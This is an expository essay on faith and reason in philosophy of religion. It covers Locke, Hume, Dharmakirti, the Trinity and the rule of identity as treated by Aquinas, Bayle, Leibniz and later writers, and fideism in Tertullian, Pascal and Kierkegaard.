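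Locke asks enthusiasts, who claim direct revelation from God, whether they see that a statement is true or that it came from God. If they see that it is true, as they might see the truth of a theorem in Euclid, they do not need a revelation. If they do not, they are relying on God's word, and they have to know that God spoke. Locke thinks enthusiasts have only a strong feeling to go on, so they reason in a circle. They believe the message because it is a revelation, and they take it for a revelation because they firmly believe it.

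A strong feeling that a revelation comes from God cannot show that it does, because people who contradict each other have equally strong feelings. Before his conversion, Saint Paul was sure that he was right to persecute Christians. Locke adds that Satan can pass himself off as an angel of light, and that the people he deceives are just as sure of their inspiration as anyone else.

An enthusiast might reply that some experiences need no further proof, just as we need none to believe the sun is shining when we see it. Locke discusses this comparison himself, but it supports his position more than the enthusiast's. Everyone on a beach agrees about whether it is sunny, while people who look inward for God's voice report different messages.

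According to Locke, the prophets of the Bible had outward signs as well as inner conviction. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed and watched his rod turn into a snake. Gideon, sent by an angel to fight the Midianites, still asked for a sign. Where no sign appears, Locke allows people to accept a prompting that agrees with reason or Scripture. Testing it against Scripture, like following the rule in Deuteronomy 13, means judging a new message by an old one, so people still need a reason to accept the old one.

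### Rival signs

A few years later, Locke described these credentials in *A Discourse of Miracles*. He defines a miracle as an event that a spectator can perceive but not understand, that seems to him contrary to the course of nature, and that he takes to be divine. Locke accepts that this makes a miracle depend partly on who is watching. He argues that only philosophers could say what the laws of nature are, if even they could, and that nobody knows the limits of what angels can do. A definition that required knowing either would be useless to ordinary people, who most need signs.

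Locke's rule for cases where both sides produce wonders is to follow the greater power. When Moses confronted Pharaoh, the Egyptian sorcerers also produced snakes, blood and frogs, and a spectator could not have told which side God was on. But Moses's snake ate theirs, and he produced lice when they could not. Locke thinks God, whose power has no equal, would never let an impostor perform greater wonders than his own messenger.

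Moses's warning in Deuteronomy 13 is a problem for this rule, because there God allows a false prophet's sign to succeed and gives the people no greater sign against it. Locke's second condition covers this case. A messenger cannot come from God if he contradicts the moral rules and religious truths that reason can discover, such as that there is only one God. This excludes the idolatrous prophet, but it helps little with mysteries, since reason cannot discover whether they are true. Two messengers could agree about morality and that there is only one God, but disagree about whether God is three persons.

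Almost nobody has watched such a contest, and for everyone born later the evidence is a report. Locke says that a person who believes the history of a miracle "puts himself in the place of a spectator".

### Reports of miracles

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked this step in "Of Miracles", the tenth section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He begins from a principle close to Locke's, that a wise person proportions belief to evidence. People trust witnesses because they have found that witnesses are usually right. But they also know from experience how nature behaves, and a miracle, by Hume's definition, breaks a law of nature. The evidence for that law, he says, is as strong as evidence from experience can be, and all of it counts against the report of a miracle.

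David Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks which is less likely, that this happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken, as people are every day.

Hume then argues that no actual report has met this standard. He thinks that no miracle has had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense and education, that people enjoy wonders and like passing them on, and that such stories come mainly from ignorant nations. Rival religions also report their own miracles, and he says that each set counts against the others. He accepts that testimony could establish a miracle, and he would believe that the whole earth had been dark for eight days if writers in every language agreed that it had. But he denies that human testimony can prove a miracle well enough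 to make it the foundation of a religion.

The main reply is that testimony often makes very improbable events believable. The Welsh minister and mathematician Richard Price answered Hume in 1767 with the example of a lottery. The odds against any particular result are huge, yet people believe an ordinary newspaper that prints it. An event can be very improbable before anyone reports it and still be believable afterwards, because that depends on how likely the report would be if the event had not happened. A newspaper is very unlikely to print that exact number by mistake.

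Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, argued in 1837 that several witnesses strengthen the reply. If the odds against an event are a billion to one, and each witness gives the right answer 99 times in 100, then each independent witness who reports the event multiplies the odds in its favour by 99. Five such witnesses make the event more than nine times as likely to have happened as not.

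This calculation seems to refute the idea that testimony could never be strong enough to establish a miracle. It gives less support to the miracles of any actual religion, because it assumes that the witnesses are independent. Five friends who have prayed and grieved together and discussed the event for years may count as little more than one witness. Hume's doubts about how religious reports arise are doubts about independence, and they have to be answered case by case.

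Hume's argument from rival religions is weaker. According to *Locke and Hume on competing miracles*, Locke would answer that the best evidence supports the true revelation, so believers can dismiss the inferior evidence for other religions as misleading. This strategy is sound in principle. If one person saw a car up close and another saw it from a train at dusk, their disagreement about its colour gives little reason to doubt the first. But Christians still have to show that their witnesses were better placed than those of other religions.

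Even a proven miracle would not prove a doctrine. If a man rose from the dead, it would not follow that God is three and one. His followers would also need to claim that God raised him in order to vouch for what he taught, and other powers, such as Aquinas's demons, might do something remarkable for reasons of their own.

Hume closes by saying, jokingly, that even now no reasonable person can believe Christianity without a miracle, by which he means that faith overturns all the principles of a believer's understanding. Aquinas had said almost the same thing in earnest five centuries earlier. He thought human assent to such teaching was the greatest of miracles, and he took it as evidence for the teaching.

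### From what people can check to what they cannot

Dharmakirti, a seventh-century Indian Buddhist philosopher, tested scripture without using miracles. According to *Can human beings receive knowledge*, he and his predecessor Dignaga accepted only sensation and inference as sources of new knowledge, and denied that non-human beings reveal knowledge to people in some special way. Dharmakirti therefore had to explain why a Buddhist should believe anything just because the Buddha said it.

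Tillemans (1999), in *Scripture, Logic, Language*, explains that Dharmakirti sorted things into three kinds. People can perceive some things, such as a vase. They can prove others by ordinary inference, such as that sounds are impermanent. A few are radically inaccessible, such as the heavens and the detailed workings of karma, the law by which a person's deeds bring results in later lives. Dharmakirti allowed appeals to scripture only for this last kind, and he thought rival schools were wrong to quote scripture on questions that perception or argument could settle.

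For Dharmakirti, a scripture also has to pass a three-part test before anyone may rely on it. Neither perception nor ordinary inference may refute it, and what it teaches about inaccessible things must be free of contradiction. Tillemans shows that Dharmakirti then argues from experience, which is a stronger argument than saying nobody has found a mistake in the text. He reasons that because the scripture has proved trustworthy on matters people can examine, they should judge it trustworthy on those they cannot.

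Dharmakirti gives a second version of the argument, based on the Buddha's most important teaching, the four noble truths: that life involves suffering, that craving causes it, that it can end, and that there is a path to its end. Dharmakirti thought that people could establish these truths by ordinary inference, and that if the Buddha was right about them, he was probably right about karma too.

Buddhists had used similar arguments before. In the sixth century, Dharmapala imagined an outsider complaining that the Buddha's discourses also contain scarcely believable things, such as miraculous transformations. He answered with a verse by the earlier philosopher Aryadeva, who told doubters to look at the Buddha's teaching on voidness, roughly the doctrine that nothing has a fixed nature of its own. They could confirm this teaching by reasoning and then trust the Buddha on the rest. Aryadeva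 also argued that because rival teachers were wrong about what people could examine, they must be wrong about the rest. This doesn't follow, because a teacher with a mistaken theory of matter could still be right about heaven, although his mistake would remove one reason for believing him.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats being right about one subject as evidence of being right about another. Smoke is good evidence of fire because fire produces smoke, but it is much less clear what connects being right about suffering with being right about which deed leads to which rebirth. Buddhists would have to answer that the same awakening gave the Buddha both kinds of knowledge, but listeners cannot check that either.

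According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dharmakirti held that people rely on scripture about inaccessible things because they have no other way to know about them, but that scripture is always fallible and "has no claim to certainty". His eighth-century commentator Shakyabuddhi added that people who want to set out on the spiritual path cannot do without scripture, although it is not grounded in objective facts.

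Suppose a family moves into an old house and finds notes left by the previous owner. The notes are right about the stopcock, the fuse box and the window that sticks. There is also a note about an old well under the patio. The family won't dig up the patio to check, but they would be sensible not to park a lorry on it. Dharmakirti thought a Buddhist should treat scripture about karma in roughly this way, acting on it without being certain of it. His position is more modest than Aquinas's, and the argument supports it better. Later Buddhist scholars in India and Tibet made the position more rigid.

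### What a track record can show

Suppose that a stranger arrives in a village and starts answering questions. The villagers think there is a 60 per cent chance that he is always honest and all his answers are right, a 10 per cent chance that he is selective and his answers are right only when people can check them, and a 30 per cent chance that he is guessing and will be right half the time. These numbers are invented for illustration.

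The villagers now check some of his answers, and all of them are correct. To update their estimates, they multiply each starting chance by the probability that such a man would have given those answers, then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. An honest man and a selective man were both certain to get every checked answer right, so their figures are multiplied by 1. The guesser's figure is halved for each answer checked.

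| Correct answers checked | Honest throughout | Selective | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 14.1% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 85.7% | 14.3% | less than 0.0001% |

Checking is very good at ruling out the guesser. After 20 correct answers, the guesser has a negligible probability, the honest man about 86 per cent, and the selective man about 14 per cent. A thousand more correct answers would barely change these figures. The honest man was six times as likely as the selective man at the start and remains so however long the villagers go on checking. The selective man is now slightly more likely than he was at first, because ruling out the guesser raised the probability of both the others.

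The final figures therefore depend on what the villagers thought before they checked anything. If a suspicious neighbour had started out thinking there was a 10 per cent chance that the man was honest and a 60 per cent chance that he was selective, the same 20 answers would leave her about 86 per cent sure that he was selective. She and the villagers would have seen the same evidence and reasoned equally well. This may partly explain why believers and unbelievers can disagree more after looking at the same record of prophecies.

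An unexpected check would help to tell the two men apart. Suppose the stranger answers a question that he thinks nobody will ever be able to check, and someone later finds a way. If a selective man would be right about such things only half the time, one correct answer lowers the chance that the stranger is selective from 14.3 to 7.7 per cent, and five lower it to about half a per cent. But people cannot check a mystery like the Trinity in this life, so they cannot use this test on the person who taught it. A source much cleverer than its listeners might also foresee which answers they would manage to check.

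The selective man need not be a liar. Farmers soon correct a neighbour who gives bad advice about when to sow, so he learns to give good advice. Nobody can correct him about the next world, so he may sincerely repeat the first thing he believed about it for the rest of his life. So 10 per cent may be too low a starting figure for the selective man. To lower it, the villagers would need evidence of another kind, about how he came to his beliefs about the next world and whether he learned about sowing in the same way.

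## What if a revealed truth seems to contradict reason?

A good track record can make it reasonable to believe a source about things nobody can check. It is less clear what to do when a trusted source says something that looks impossible. If a surveyor who has never made a mistake reports that a field has three straight sides and four corners, his client will ask him to look again. Most Christian theologians have held that the Trinity is above reason but not contrary to it, while their critics think it is a contradiction, like the surveyor's report.

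### The Trinity and the rule of identity

Logicians accept the rule that things identical to the same thing are identical to each other. If the morning star is Venus and the evening star is Venus, then the morning star is the evening star. Christians hold that the Father is God, that the Son is God, and that the Father is not the Son. If "is" means identity here too, the first two statements imply that the Father is the Son, which contradicts the third.

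The word "is" need not mean identity. Anna is a dentist and Boris is a dentist, but Anna is not Boris. If the Father and the Son are each God in the same way, the contradiction disappears. But Anna and Boris are two dentists, so the Father and the Son would be two Gods, and Christians hold that there is only one. A defender of the doctrine has to find a third meaning of "is" or explain why counting works differently for God.

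Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant scholar exiled in Rotterdam, raised this problem in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697). In the article on Pyrrho, the ancient Greek sceptic, he imagines a sceptical abbé talking to a simpler one. The sceptic argues that all reasoning rests on the rule of identity, and that the Trinity proves the rule false. "Invent all the distinctions you please", he says, and the mystery will still contradict the rule (translated by Hickson in *Bayle on évidence as a criterion of truth*, 2017). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle (1647–1706)*, the *Dictionary* confirmed Bayle's reputation as a danger to religion, although evidence from his deathbed seems to show that he remained a Calvinist.

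Theologians and philosophers had dealt with such clashes for centuries before Bayle. Most of them began from the principle that one truth cannot contradict another.

### Truth cannot contradict truth

In chapter 7 of the first book of *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that faith and reason cannot conflict because both come from God. An honest teacher teaches only what he also holds to be true. God gave people their knowledge of first principles, such as that a whole is greater than its part, so these principles are part of God's own wisdom. If he revealed something contrary to them, he would contradict himself. Aquinas adds that contradictory beliefs keep the mind from reaching the truth, and God would not do that to minds he had made.

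He concludes that every argument against the faith contains a mistake. Such an argument may be fallacious or merely probable, but it is never a proof from first principles, so it can be answered.

Most people treat a well-known trick in algebra in this way. Let a equal b. Multiply both sides by a, subtract b² from both sides and factorise, and the result is (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancel (a − b), and a + b = b. If a and b are both 1, then 2 = 1. A pupil who cannot find the mistake is still right to be sure that there is one. (It is the cancelling, which divides both sides by zero.)

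The pupil can check by counting that 2 is not 1, but a believer has no such independent check on the Trinity. Unless he can find the mistake in an argument against the doctrine, he can be only as sure that the argument contains a mistake as he is that God revealed the doctrine. If God cannot reveal a contradiction, as Aquinas held, then anyone who proves that a doctrine is contradictory has also proved that God did not reveal it.

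Few objections to a doctrine are strict proofs. The lecturer at the University of Notre Dame points out that Aquinas would win too easily if he only had to show this, since an argument can fall short of proof and still be overwhelmingly probable. He therefore credits Aquinas with the stronger claim that no argument against the faith is ever so good that its rivals become unreasonable, which has to be defended against each argument separately. According to te Velde, Aquinas thought a wise person should take rival opinions seriously and work out how people came to believe them, instead of blaming them on malice or stupidity.

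Averroes (Ibn Rushd), a twelfth-century philosopher and judge in Muslim Spain, argues in the *Decisive Treatise* that the Qur'an tells people to reflect on the world, that proof is the best way to do so, and that truth does not oppose truth. There is no conflict if scripture does not mention what philosophers have proved, or if its plain meaning agrees with the proof. If the plain meaning disagrees, people who can follow the proof should read the words figuratively, within the limits of ordinary Arabic usage. Many Muslim theologians already did this with verses that seem to give God a body, and Aquinas did the same with "the arm of God".

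The rule is only as reliable as the proofs it depends on. Averroes followed Aristotle in holding that the world had always existed, and he cited a verse in which God's throne is already on the water when God creates the heavens and the earth. A reader who changed his idea of creation to fit Aristotle's arguments would have relied on reasoning that hardly any physicist now accepts.

The rule also works better for verses than for creeds. A verse about a throne may well be a figure of speech, but the bishops who formulated the Trinity in the fourth century chose their words to exclude the easier readings.

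### The condemnation of 1277

On 7 March 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned 219 propositions that he said teachers in the university's arts faculty were discussing. Some concerned the eternity of the world, others the theory that all humans share a single intellect. In his preface Tempier accused the teachers of saying that things could be true according to philosophy but not according to the Catholic faith, as if there were two contrary truths.

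Aquinas had made a similar accusation in 1270. He quoted an opponent, probably the Paris teacher Siger of Brabant, who said that reason compelled him to conclude that there is only one intellect, but that he firmly held the opposite by faith. Aquinas replied that whatever reason proves necessary must be true, and its opposite impossible. The opponent was in effect saying that Christians believe something even God could not make true.

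Historians have found no one among these teachers whose surviving writings claim that two contradictory statements can both be true. Siger said that where the philosophers and the faith disagree, people should hold to the faith. His colleague Boethius of Dacia gave a more careful account. He argued that a natural scientist works only from natural causes, and no natural cause could have produced a first motion, so the scientist is right to deny, as a scientist, that there was one. The Christian is also right to say, without qualification, that the world began, because God is not a natural cause. Similarly, a chess teacher is right that a pawn can never move backwards, although any child can pick one up and put it back a square.

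Some historians wonder how sincere the teachers were, since they had good reason to be careful. But Boethius's solution is logically sound, because the scientist's statement has an unspoken condition that the Christian's lacks. Bayle later made a similar defense of some Lutheran theologians who had said that some conclusions are true in philosophy and false in theology. In *Dialogues of Maximus and Themistius* (2016 translation), he took them to mean that people would have to accept these conclusions if theology did not oppose them.

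The solution does not help with the Trinity. The rule of identity has no condition about natural causes, so God cannot be an exception to it in the way he can be to the laws of motion.

### Bayle's balance

An abbé in Bayle's *Dictionary* uses a Catholic colleague's belief in the Trinity to argue for scepticism, without claiming that the doctrine is false. Many philosophers of the time, following Descartes, held that people can recognise a truth by its *évidence*, the clearness and distinctness with which the mind perceives it. The abbé says that nothing is clearer than the rule of identity, yet his colleague has to think it false because he believes in the Trinity. The abbé concludes that clearness does not guarantee truth, and that nothing else does either.

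Hickson finds a hidden assumption in the abbé's argument. The abbé must be certain that the Trinity contradicts the rule, and his only reason to be certain is that nobody will ever show that it doesn't. Without that certainty, he can conclude only that clearness *may* not guarantee truth.

Unlike his abbé, Bayle kept clearness as the mark of truth in his last works, but he said that it comes in degrees, and he compared the mind to a balance that tips towards the clearer of two ideas. He applied this to the problem of evil. It seems clear that a perfect being does everything well, and also that a good being does not let those it loves fall into misery if it can prevent it. But in Genesis God lets Adam and Eve fall, so Bayle cannot keep both principles. He gives up the second because the first is clearer to him, and he admits that he cannot explain how a good God could have allowed the Fall.

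Jean Le Clerc, a Protestant scholar in Amsterdam, thought this was impossible. He said nobody in his right mind can think an evident statement is false once he understands it, so anyone who finds evident and unanswerable objections to a doctrine must reject it. Bayle replied that philosophers reject evident statements all the time. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi believed in round atoms with no parts, even though a round atom sitting on a flat surface seems to have at least two parts, one that touches the surface and one that does not. This example is good evidence that people can reject evident statements, but it doesn't show that they should, because Gassendi may have been wrong.

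The historian Richard Popkin asked why anyone should be impressed by very clear principles if clearness does not guarantee truth. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is still useful, but only because its owner can check whether there is a fire. Bayle has no similar way to find out how often clear principles are true.

The balance also works less well for the Trinity than for the problem of evil. A believer would have to find it clearer that God revealed the doctrine than that two things identical to a third are identical to each other. Bayle said the mind may also tip towards an idea because of feeling or habit. This explains how people can believe the doctrine, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe it.

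### Explaining, comprehending, proving and upholding

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Bayle in the *Theodicy* (1710), which opens with a long dissertation on the agreement of faith with reason. As Antognazza explains in *The Conformity of Faith with Reason in the "Discours Préliminaire"* (2011), Leibniz also had in mind the Socinians, Christians who rejected the Trinity as irrational. If he had defended the doctrine by making an exception to the rule of identity, he would have conceded that it was irrational.

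Leibniz kept the rule and said that the word "God" changes its meaning. In "the Father is God" it refers to a person of the Godhead, and in "there is one God" it refers to the divine substance. The argument then fails because it uses one word in two senses, as if "the bank is steep" and "the bank is closed on Sundays" had to be about the same thing. This does not explain how three persons can each be wholly divine without being three Gods, but he thought a believer did not have to explain that.

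Leibniz accused Bayle of confusing four things people might do with a mystery. To explain it is to say enough about its meaning for people to believe something and not just repeat sounds. To comprehend it is to have clear and complete ideas of everything in it. To prove it is to derive it by pure reason. To uphold it is to answer the objections to it. According to Leibniz, believers can explain a mystery imperfectly, as people explain light without comprehending its whole nature. They cannot comprehend it, so they cannot prove it either, because people can comprehend anything they can prove by pure reason. But they must be able to uphold it.

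They have to do this because the evidence that God revealed a mystery gives only "moral certainty", a very high confidence that falls short of proof. A proof that the mystery was false would outweigh that evidence. Leibniz also says that an unanswerable objection to a claim is a proof against it. There can be no proof against a truth, so Bayle could not consistently call the objections unanswerable and go on believing. In a late reply to Le Clerc, Bayle denied that there were any proofs against the faith, and Leibniz thought this admission ended the quarrel. Bayle probably used "unanswerable" to mean only that nobody had yet found the answer.

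Bayle argued that people could answer objections to a mystery only if they had mastered the mystery. Leibniz replied that they can sometimes answer an objection just by denying one premise or pointing out that a word has two meanings. He compared the believer to the commander of a besieged fort, who can stay behind his walls while the attackers try to break through.

One of Leibniz's examples comes from geometry rather than religion. An acquaintance argued that a line cannot be divided for ever. He imagined cutting a line in half, then cutting one of the halves in half, and so on towards one end. The pieces would add up to the whole line, and the line ends, so he concluded that there would have to be a last piece. But that piece could also be cut in half, which he took to be a contradiction. Leibniz answered that the line has a last point but no last piece. He did not need to understand infinity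 fully to see that his acquaintance had assumed a last piece without proof.

### Who has to prove what

Leibniz is right that someone who calls a doctrine contradictory should be able to derive the contradiction. He borrowed the legal term "presumption", which means a claim that counts as true until somebody proves the opposite. The Socinians observed that nothing in nature is one being in three persons, and Leibniz replied that such observations can make the Trinity improbable but not impossible.

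But every other religion can claim the same presumption. Antognazza thinks Leibniz could safely admit this, because he expected the historical evidence to favor Christianity over its rivals. This seems right, but it means that upholding a doctrine does very little to support it. The claim that God is *four* persons in one substance would withstand the same objections.

A defender can also win by being vague, because an opponent cannot prove a statement contradictory until somebody fixes its meaning. Leibniz says that the more obscure the subject, the harder the opponent's task. Believers who adjust the meaning of "person" whenever someone objects will never lose the argument, but after enough adjustments it is hard to say what they believe.

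His position is weakest on objections that are strong but are not proofs. He says these do not matter, because everyone agrees that the mysteries look improbable to reason. But his evidence that God revealed the mysteries is not a proof either, so it is not obvious why strong evidence should count for them but not against them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 90 per cent sure that God revealed the Trinity. She then learns that theologians have looked for centuries for the mistake in the argument from identity and still do not agree on where it is. For simplicity, assume that if God did not reveal the doctrine, it is a contradiction and there is no mistake to find. If God did reveal it, there is a mistake, and she thinks there was a 10 per cent chance that theologians would still disagree about where it is. Her odds fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, so she should now be about 47 per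 cent sure. If she had put that chance at 90 per cent, she would still be about 89 per cent sure.

The result depends mostly on how likely people are to miss a mistake of this kind.

### Defending paradox today

The theologian James Anderson gives a reason to think that people are very likely to miss when a word is being used in two senses. In *Paradox in Christian Theology* (2007), he accepts that the Trinity and the Incarnation look contradictory, and he argues that attempts to remove this appearance have usually changed the doctrines. He thinks the contradictions are only apparent because, as Leibniz said, a word has two senses, but that people may be unable to say how the senses differ.

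Suppose people who knew only flat shapes heard from a reliable source that an object was both a circle and a triangle. They would see a contradiction, because no flat shape is both. The object is a cone, which looks like a circle from below and a triangle from the side, but they have no concept of "below" and could not explain the difference. Anderson argues that God is so unlike anything else people know that they should expect their best descriptions of him to seem contradictory in the same way. If he is right, the apparent contradiction is poor evidence against the Trinity, and the woman in the example can stay close to 90 per cent.

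The same argument would also excuse a real contradiction, because the flat people would have heard the same words if the source had been wrong about the shape. Anderson can answer that they should accept a paradox only when they have good independent reasons to trust both halves of it, but that answer depends on how good those reasons are.

Dale Tuggy, an American Christian philosopher who rejects the Trinity, thinks they are usually not good enough. In "On Positive Mysterianism" (2011), he argues that an apparent contradiction is strong evidence of falsehood, and that a Christian who finds one in their interpretation of the Bible has good reason to suspect the interpretation. This is close to Averroes' rule, except that Tuggy does not require a proof. His argument has some force against the Trinity in particular, because no passage of the Bible sets out the whole doctrine. Theologians put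 it together from passages that call the Son God, distinguish him from the Father, or insist on one God. The flat people would likewise be sensible to ask whether "triangle" was a mistranslation. Trinitarians reply that every simpler interpretation has to explain away some of these passages, and logic cannot settle that dispute about texts.

In *The Contradictory Christ* (2021) and *Divine Contradiction* (2023), the American logician Jc Beall argues that the Incarnation and the Trinity are contradictory and also true, a position Leibniz thought nobody could accept. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who accepted one would have to accept every other claim too. Beall uses a weaker logic in which this does not follow. Unlike Kierkegaard, who thought the paradox of God becoming man offends the understanding, he thinks Christians can accept the contradiction and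 go on reasoning carefully. But if contradictions can be true of God, proving that a doctrine is contradictory no longer proves that it is false, and believers would lose one of the few ways they have of finding out that they have misunderstood a revelation.

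## What happens when faith is separated from reason?

Everyone in the dispute about contradictions, including Beall, thought that believers should be able to defend their faith with arguments. Fideists think that faith needs arguments much less, or not at all. Some hold that people may believe a religion even against the evidence, while others hold only that people may believe where the evidence cannot settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, the philosopher John Bishop calls the first view "counter-evidential" and the second, more moderate view, which he defends, "supra-evidential".

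Suppose a woman's brother goes missing in a shipwreck. If nobody knows whether his lifeboat got away, moderate fideists would allow her to believe that he is alive. If divers have found and identified his body, only a strict fideist could defend that belief.

Very few people have called themselves fideists. French theologians were using the word by 1854, and it spread about 25 years later, when Catholics who wanted to revive Aquinas's account of faith and reason used it to criticize other Catholics who relied on tradition. Philosophers have since applied it to much earlier people, beginning with Tertullian (c. 160–230), a Christian writer from Carthage in North Africa.

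### What Tertullian wrote

Tertullian never wrote the sentence he is best known for, "I believe because it is absurd". The words he did write come from *On the Flesh of Christ*, part of a dispute with other Christians. Marcion, a second-century teacher, thought it unworthy of God to be born in a human body, so he taught that Christ only seemed to have one. Tertullian replied that being crucified is more shameful than being born, so Marcion ought to deny the crucifixion too. He added that if Christ had no real flesh, he did not really die or rise, and everything Christians hope for from him is "a phantom".

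Tertullian then says that he is not ashamed of the crucifixion because it is shameful, that the death of God's Son is believable because it is *ineptum*, and that the resurrection is certain because it is impossible. The nineteenth-century translation has "absurd" for *ineptum*, but the word is closer to "silly" or "out of place". English writers in the seventeenth century turned the last phrase, which was about the resurrection, into a general rule, "I believe because it is impossible", and Voltaire later changed "impossible" to "absurd".

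Scholars disagree about what Tertullian meant. James Moffatt, in *Aristotle and Tertullian* (1916), noticed that the passage resembles one in Aristotle's handbook on public speaking. Aristotle says that people believe things because they are true or because they are likely, so if people believe something very unlikely, it is probably true. For example, a man who comes home late and says that a goat got into the lift at his office may be telling the truth, because a liar would have blamed the traffic. *Absurdities impossible to invent* defends this reading of Tertullian and finds similar arguments in Augustine and in Minucius Felix, another early Christian writer.

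On this reading, Tertullian was offering evidence for the crucifixion and was not a fideist. The evidence has some force, since people inventing an impressive god would be unlikely to have him executed. But strangeness is better evidence against a lie than against a mistake, and people have sincerely believed many strange things that never happened.

The Tertullian Project's *De carne Christi* includes a different reading by Roger Pearse. Pearse notes that the surrounding chapters are about shame and worldly opinion, and he suspects that "impossible" means something like "unthinkable for a god". Neither reading makes Tertullian an enemy of reasoning. Although Tertullian asked what Athens, the city of the philosophers, had to do with Jerusalem, he also wrote that reason belongs to God, who arranged everything by it.

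### Pascal on when to submit

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left notes for a defence of Christianity that his friends published as the *Pensées*. Oklahoma State University's *Metaphysics*, a set of readings for students, reprints many of them in English. Pascal warns against two extremes, "to exclude reason, to admit reason only". He thinks the last step in reasoning is to recognise that infinitely many things are beyond reason, and that anyone who does not get this far reasons feebly.

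So people sometimes ought to submit, but Pascal adds that they must know when. In his view, some people treat everything as proved because they do not know what a proof is. Others doubt everything because they do not know where to submit, and others submit to everything because they do not know where they have to judge for themselves. Following Augustine, he holds that nobody would submit reasonably without first judging that the occasion called for it.

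A climber who follows a guide through fog submits in this way, because she has judged that she cannot see the path and that the guide knows the way. Her decision is reasonable only if she has some grounds for trusting the guide. Pascal also thinks belief needs grounds. He says that nobody should believe a thing just because they have heard it, and he lists miracles, prophecies and the spread of Christianity among the religion's proofs. But he does not think proofs are enough, because he holds that faith is a gift of God "felt by the heart", which God often gives through proofs.

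Pascal uses "the heart" to mean more than emotion. He says people know by the heart that space has three dimensions, that numbers never end and that they are not dreaming. They cannot prove these principles, but they use them to prove other things. He thinks demanding a proof of them would be as silly as demanding a direct intuition of every theorem. So the lack of a proof is no objection to believing in God by the heart.

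The comparison has the same weakness as the enthusiasts' comparison with sunlight, since people's hearts lead them to different beliefs about God. Pascal saw this problem and wrote that fancy resembles feeling so closely that people cannot tell them apart, and that each person calls the other's feeling a fancy.

### Kierkegaard's two teachers

Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855) published *Philosophical Fragments* in 1844 under the name Johannes Climacus. *Kierkegaard's Philosophical Fragments* (Evans, 2026) describes Climacus as an invented character with his own views, a humorist who is interested in Christianity but does not say where he stands. The book is an elaborate joke in which Climacus pretends to have invented a theory that closely resembles Christianity, while claiming that no human being could have invented it.

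Kierkegaard's first chapter, *A Project of Thought*, begins with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. A person cannot look for what he already knows, and he cannot look for what he does not know, because he would not know what to look for. Socrates answers that learning is remembering. In the dialogue, he asks a slave boy with no schooling to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy first doubles the side, which makes the area four times as big. After more questions, he sees that a square drawn on the diagonal is the right size, without Socrates telling him.

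If all learning is like this, a teacher only gives the learner an occasion to find what he already had. Climacus compares the teacher to a driver, who can use the whip but cannot pull the load for the horses. It makes no difference whether someone learned from Socrates or from a servant girl, and once he has understood, he can forget the teacher.

Climacus then asks what would have to be true if the teacher mattered for ever. The learner would have to lack both the truth and what Climacus calls the condition, which is the capacity to understand the truth when he hears it. Otherwise the teacher would only have reminded him of something. So the teacher has to bring both the truth and the condition. Ordinary teachers never supply the condition. An art teacher can show a child a new colour, but she cannot give sight to a blind child. Only God could supply the condition, because doing so would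 mean remaking the learner.

Climacus argues that God would have made people with the condition and would not have taken it away. He says no accident could have taken it either, because it is essential to being human. He concludes that people lost it through their own fault, which he proposes to call sin, and that the teacher who restores it is a saviour.

The step about fault is the weakest. A blow to the head can take away someone's ability to reason, which seems just as essential, and nobody would blame the victim. The whole deduction is also conditional, as Climacus admits at the end of the book. He has shown that his theory differs from Socrates', but he says that whether it is truer is a separate question. A reader who thinks Socrates was right about teachers therefore need not accept the deduction's conclusions.

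### No disciple at second hand

If God has to give each person the condition for understanding the truth, evidence cannot make anyone a believer. In Kierkegaard's *The Case of the Contemporary Disciple*, Climacus imagines a man living at the same time as the teacher who pays a hundred spies to report everything the teacher does. Another has a hundred assistants write down every syllable the teacher speaks. Neither is a disciple, because they can observe only a humble man. Someone who came home from abroad and met the teacher only as he was dying might still become one.

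Climacus calls faith a happy passion that comes with the condition. He concludes that it is not a kind of knowledge. It is not an act of will either, because people can only will what they have the capacity to do. The object of faith is the teacher, whereas a student of Spinoza's philosophy can learn the doctrine without caring about Spinoza.

People born later are therefore no worse off. In Kierkegaard's *The Disciple at Second Hand*, a tyrant rounds up every surviving witness, then starves and questions them until he has a perfect account, but he is no nearer to faith. The latest generation can point to everything Christianity has done, as Aquinas did, but Climacus answers that a lie can also be powerful. The witnesses can give later people an occasion for faith, but not the condition. If they could give that, they would be God to those who came later. Climacus thinks it would have been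 enough for them to leave a note saying they had believed that God appeared in the form of a servant, lived, taught and died.

This is almost the reverse of Locke's view, on which a Dane in 1844 should be less sure than a fisherman who was there. Climacus thinks it would be unjust for God to let an accident of time decide whom he favours. This is an attractive idea, but his theory does not quite meet that standard, because people still need the note. Nobody in Peru in the year 1000 had received it, and that was also an accident of time and place.

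Locke's question to the enthusiasts also applies here, because a person can be mistaken about having received the condition. Climacus offers no outward test of this. He says that other people have only a believer's word for his faith, and that "a lie can be stretched precisely as far as the truth".

### Objective uncertainty

Climacus returned in *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), where he says that faith requires uncertainty. If he could grasp God objectively, he would not have faith, and to keep his faith he has to hold on to the uncertainty, as if he were out over water 70,000 fathoms deep.

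One of his reasons is that historical research yields only an approximation, and a person whose eternal happiness is at stake cannot be content with that. But high stakes seem to be a reason to follow the best evidence available, as the American philosopher Robert Adams argued in the 1970s. A father whose child has swallowed poison wants the right antidote more than anything, and if he is 99 per cent sure which bottle it is, he should use that bottle.

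Climacus also says that scholars never finish, so anyone who waits for their results will wait forever, and a faith that depends on them could collapse with the next discovery. This is a better argument. A husband who promises to stay only until someone publishes a study against staying has made a weak promise. But a husband can keep a firm promise while admitting that he may have been wrong about his wife. The argument therefore supports firm commitment without showing that evidence has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

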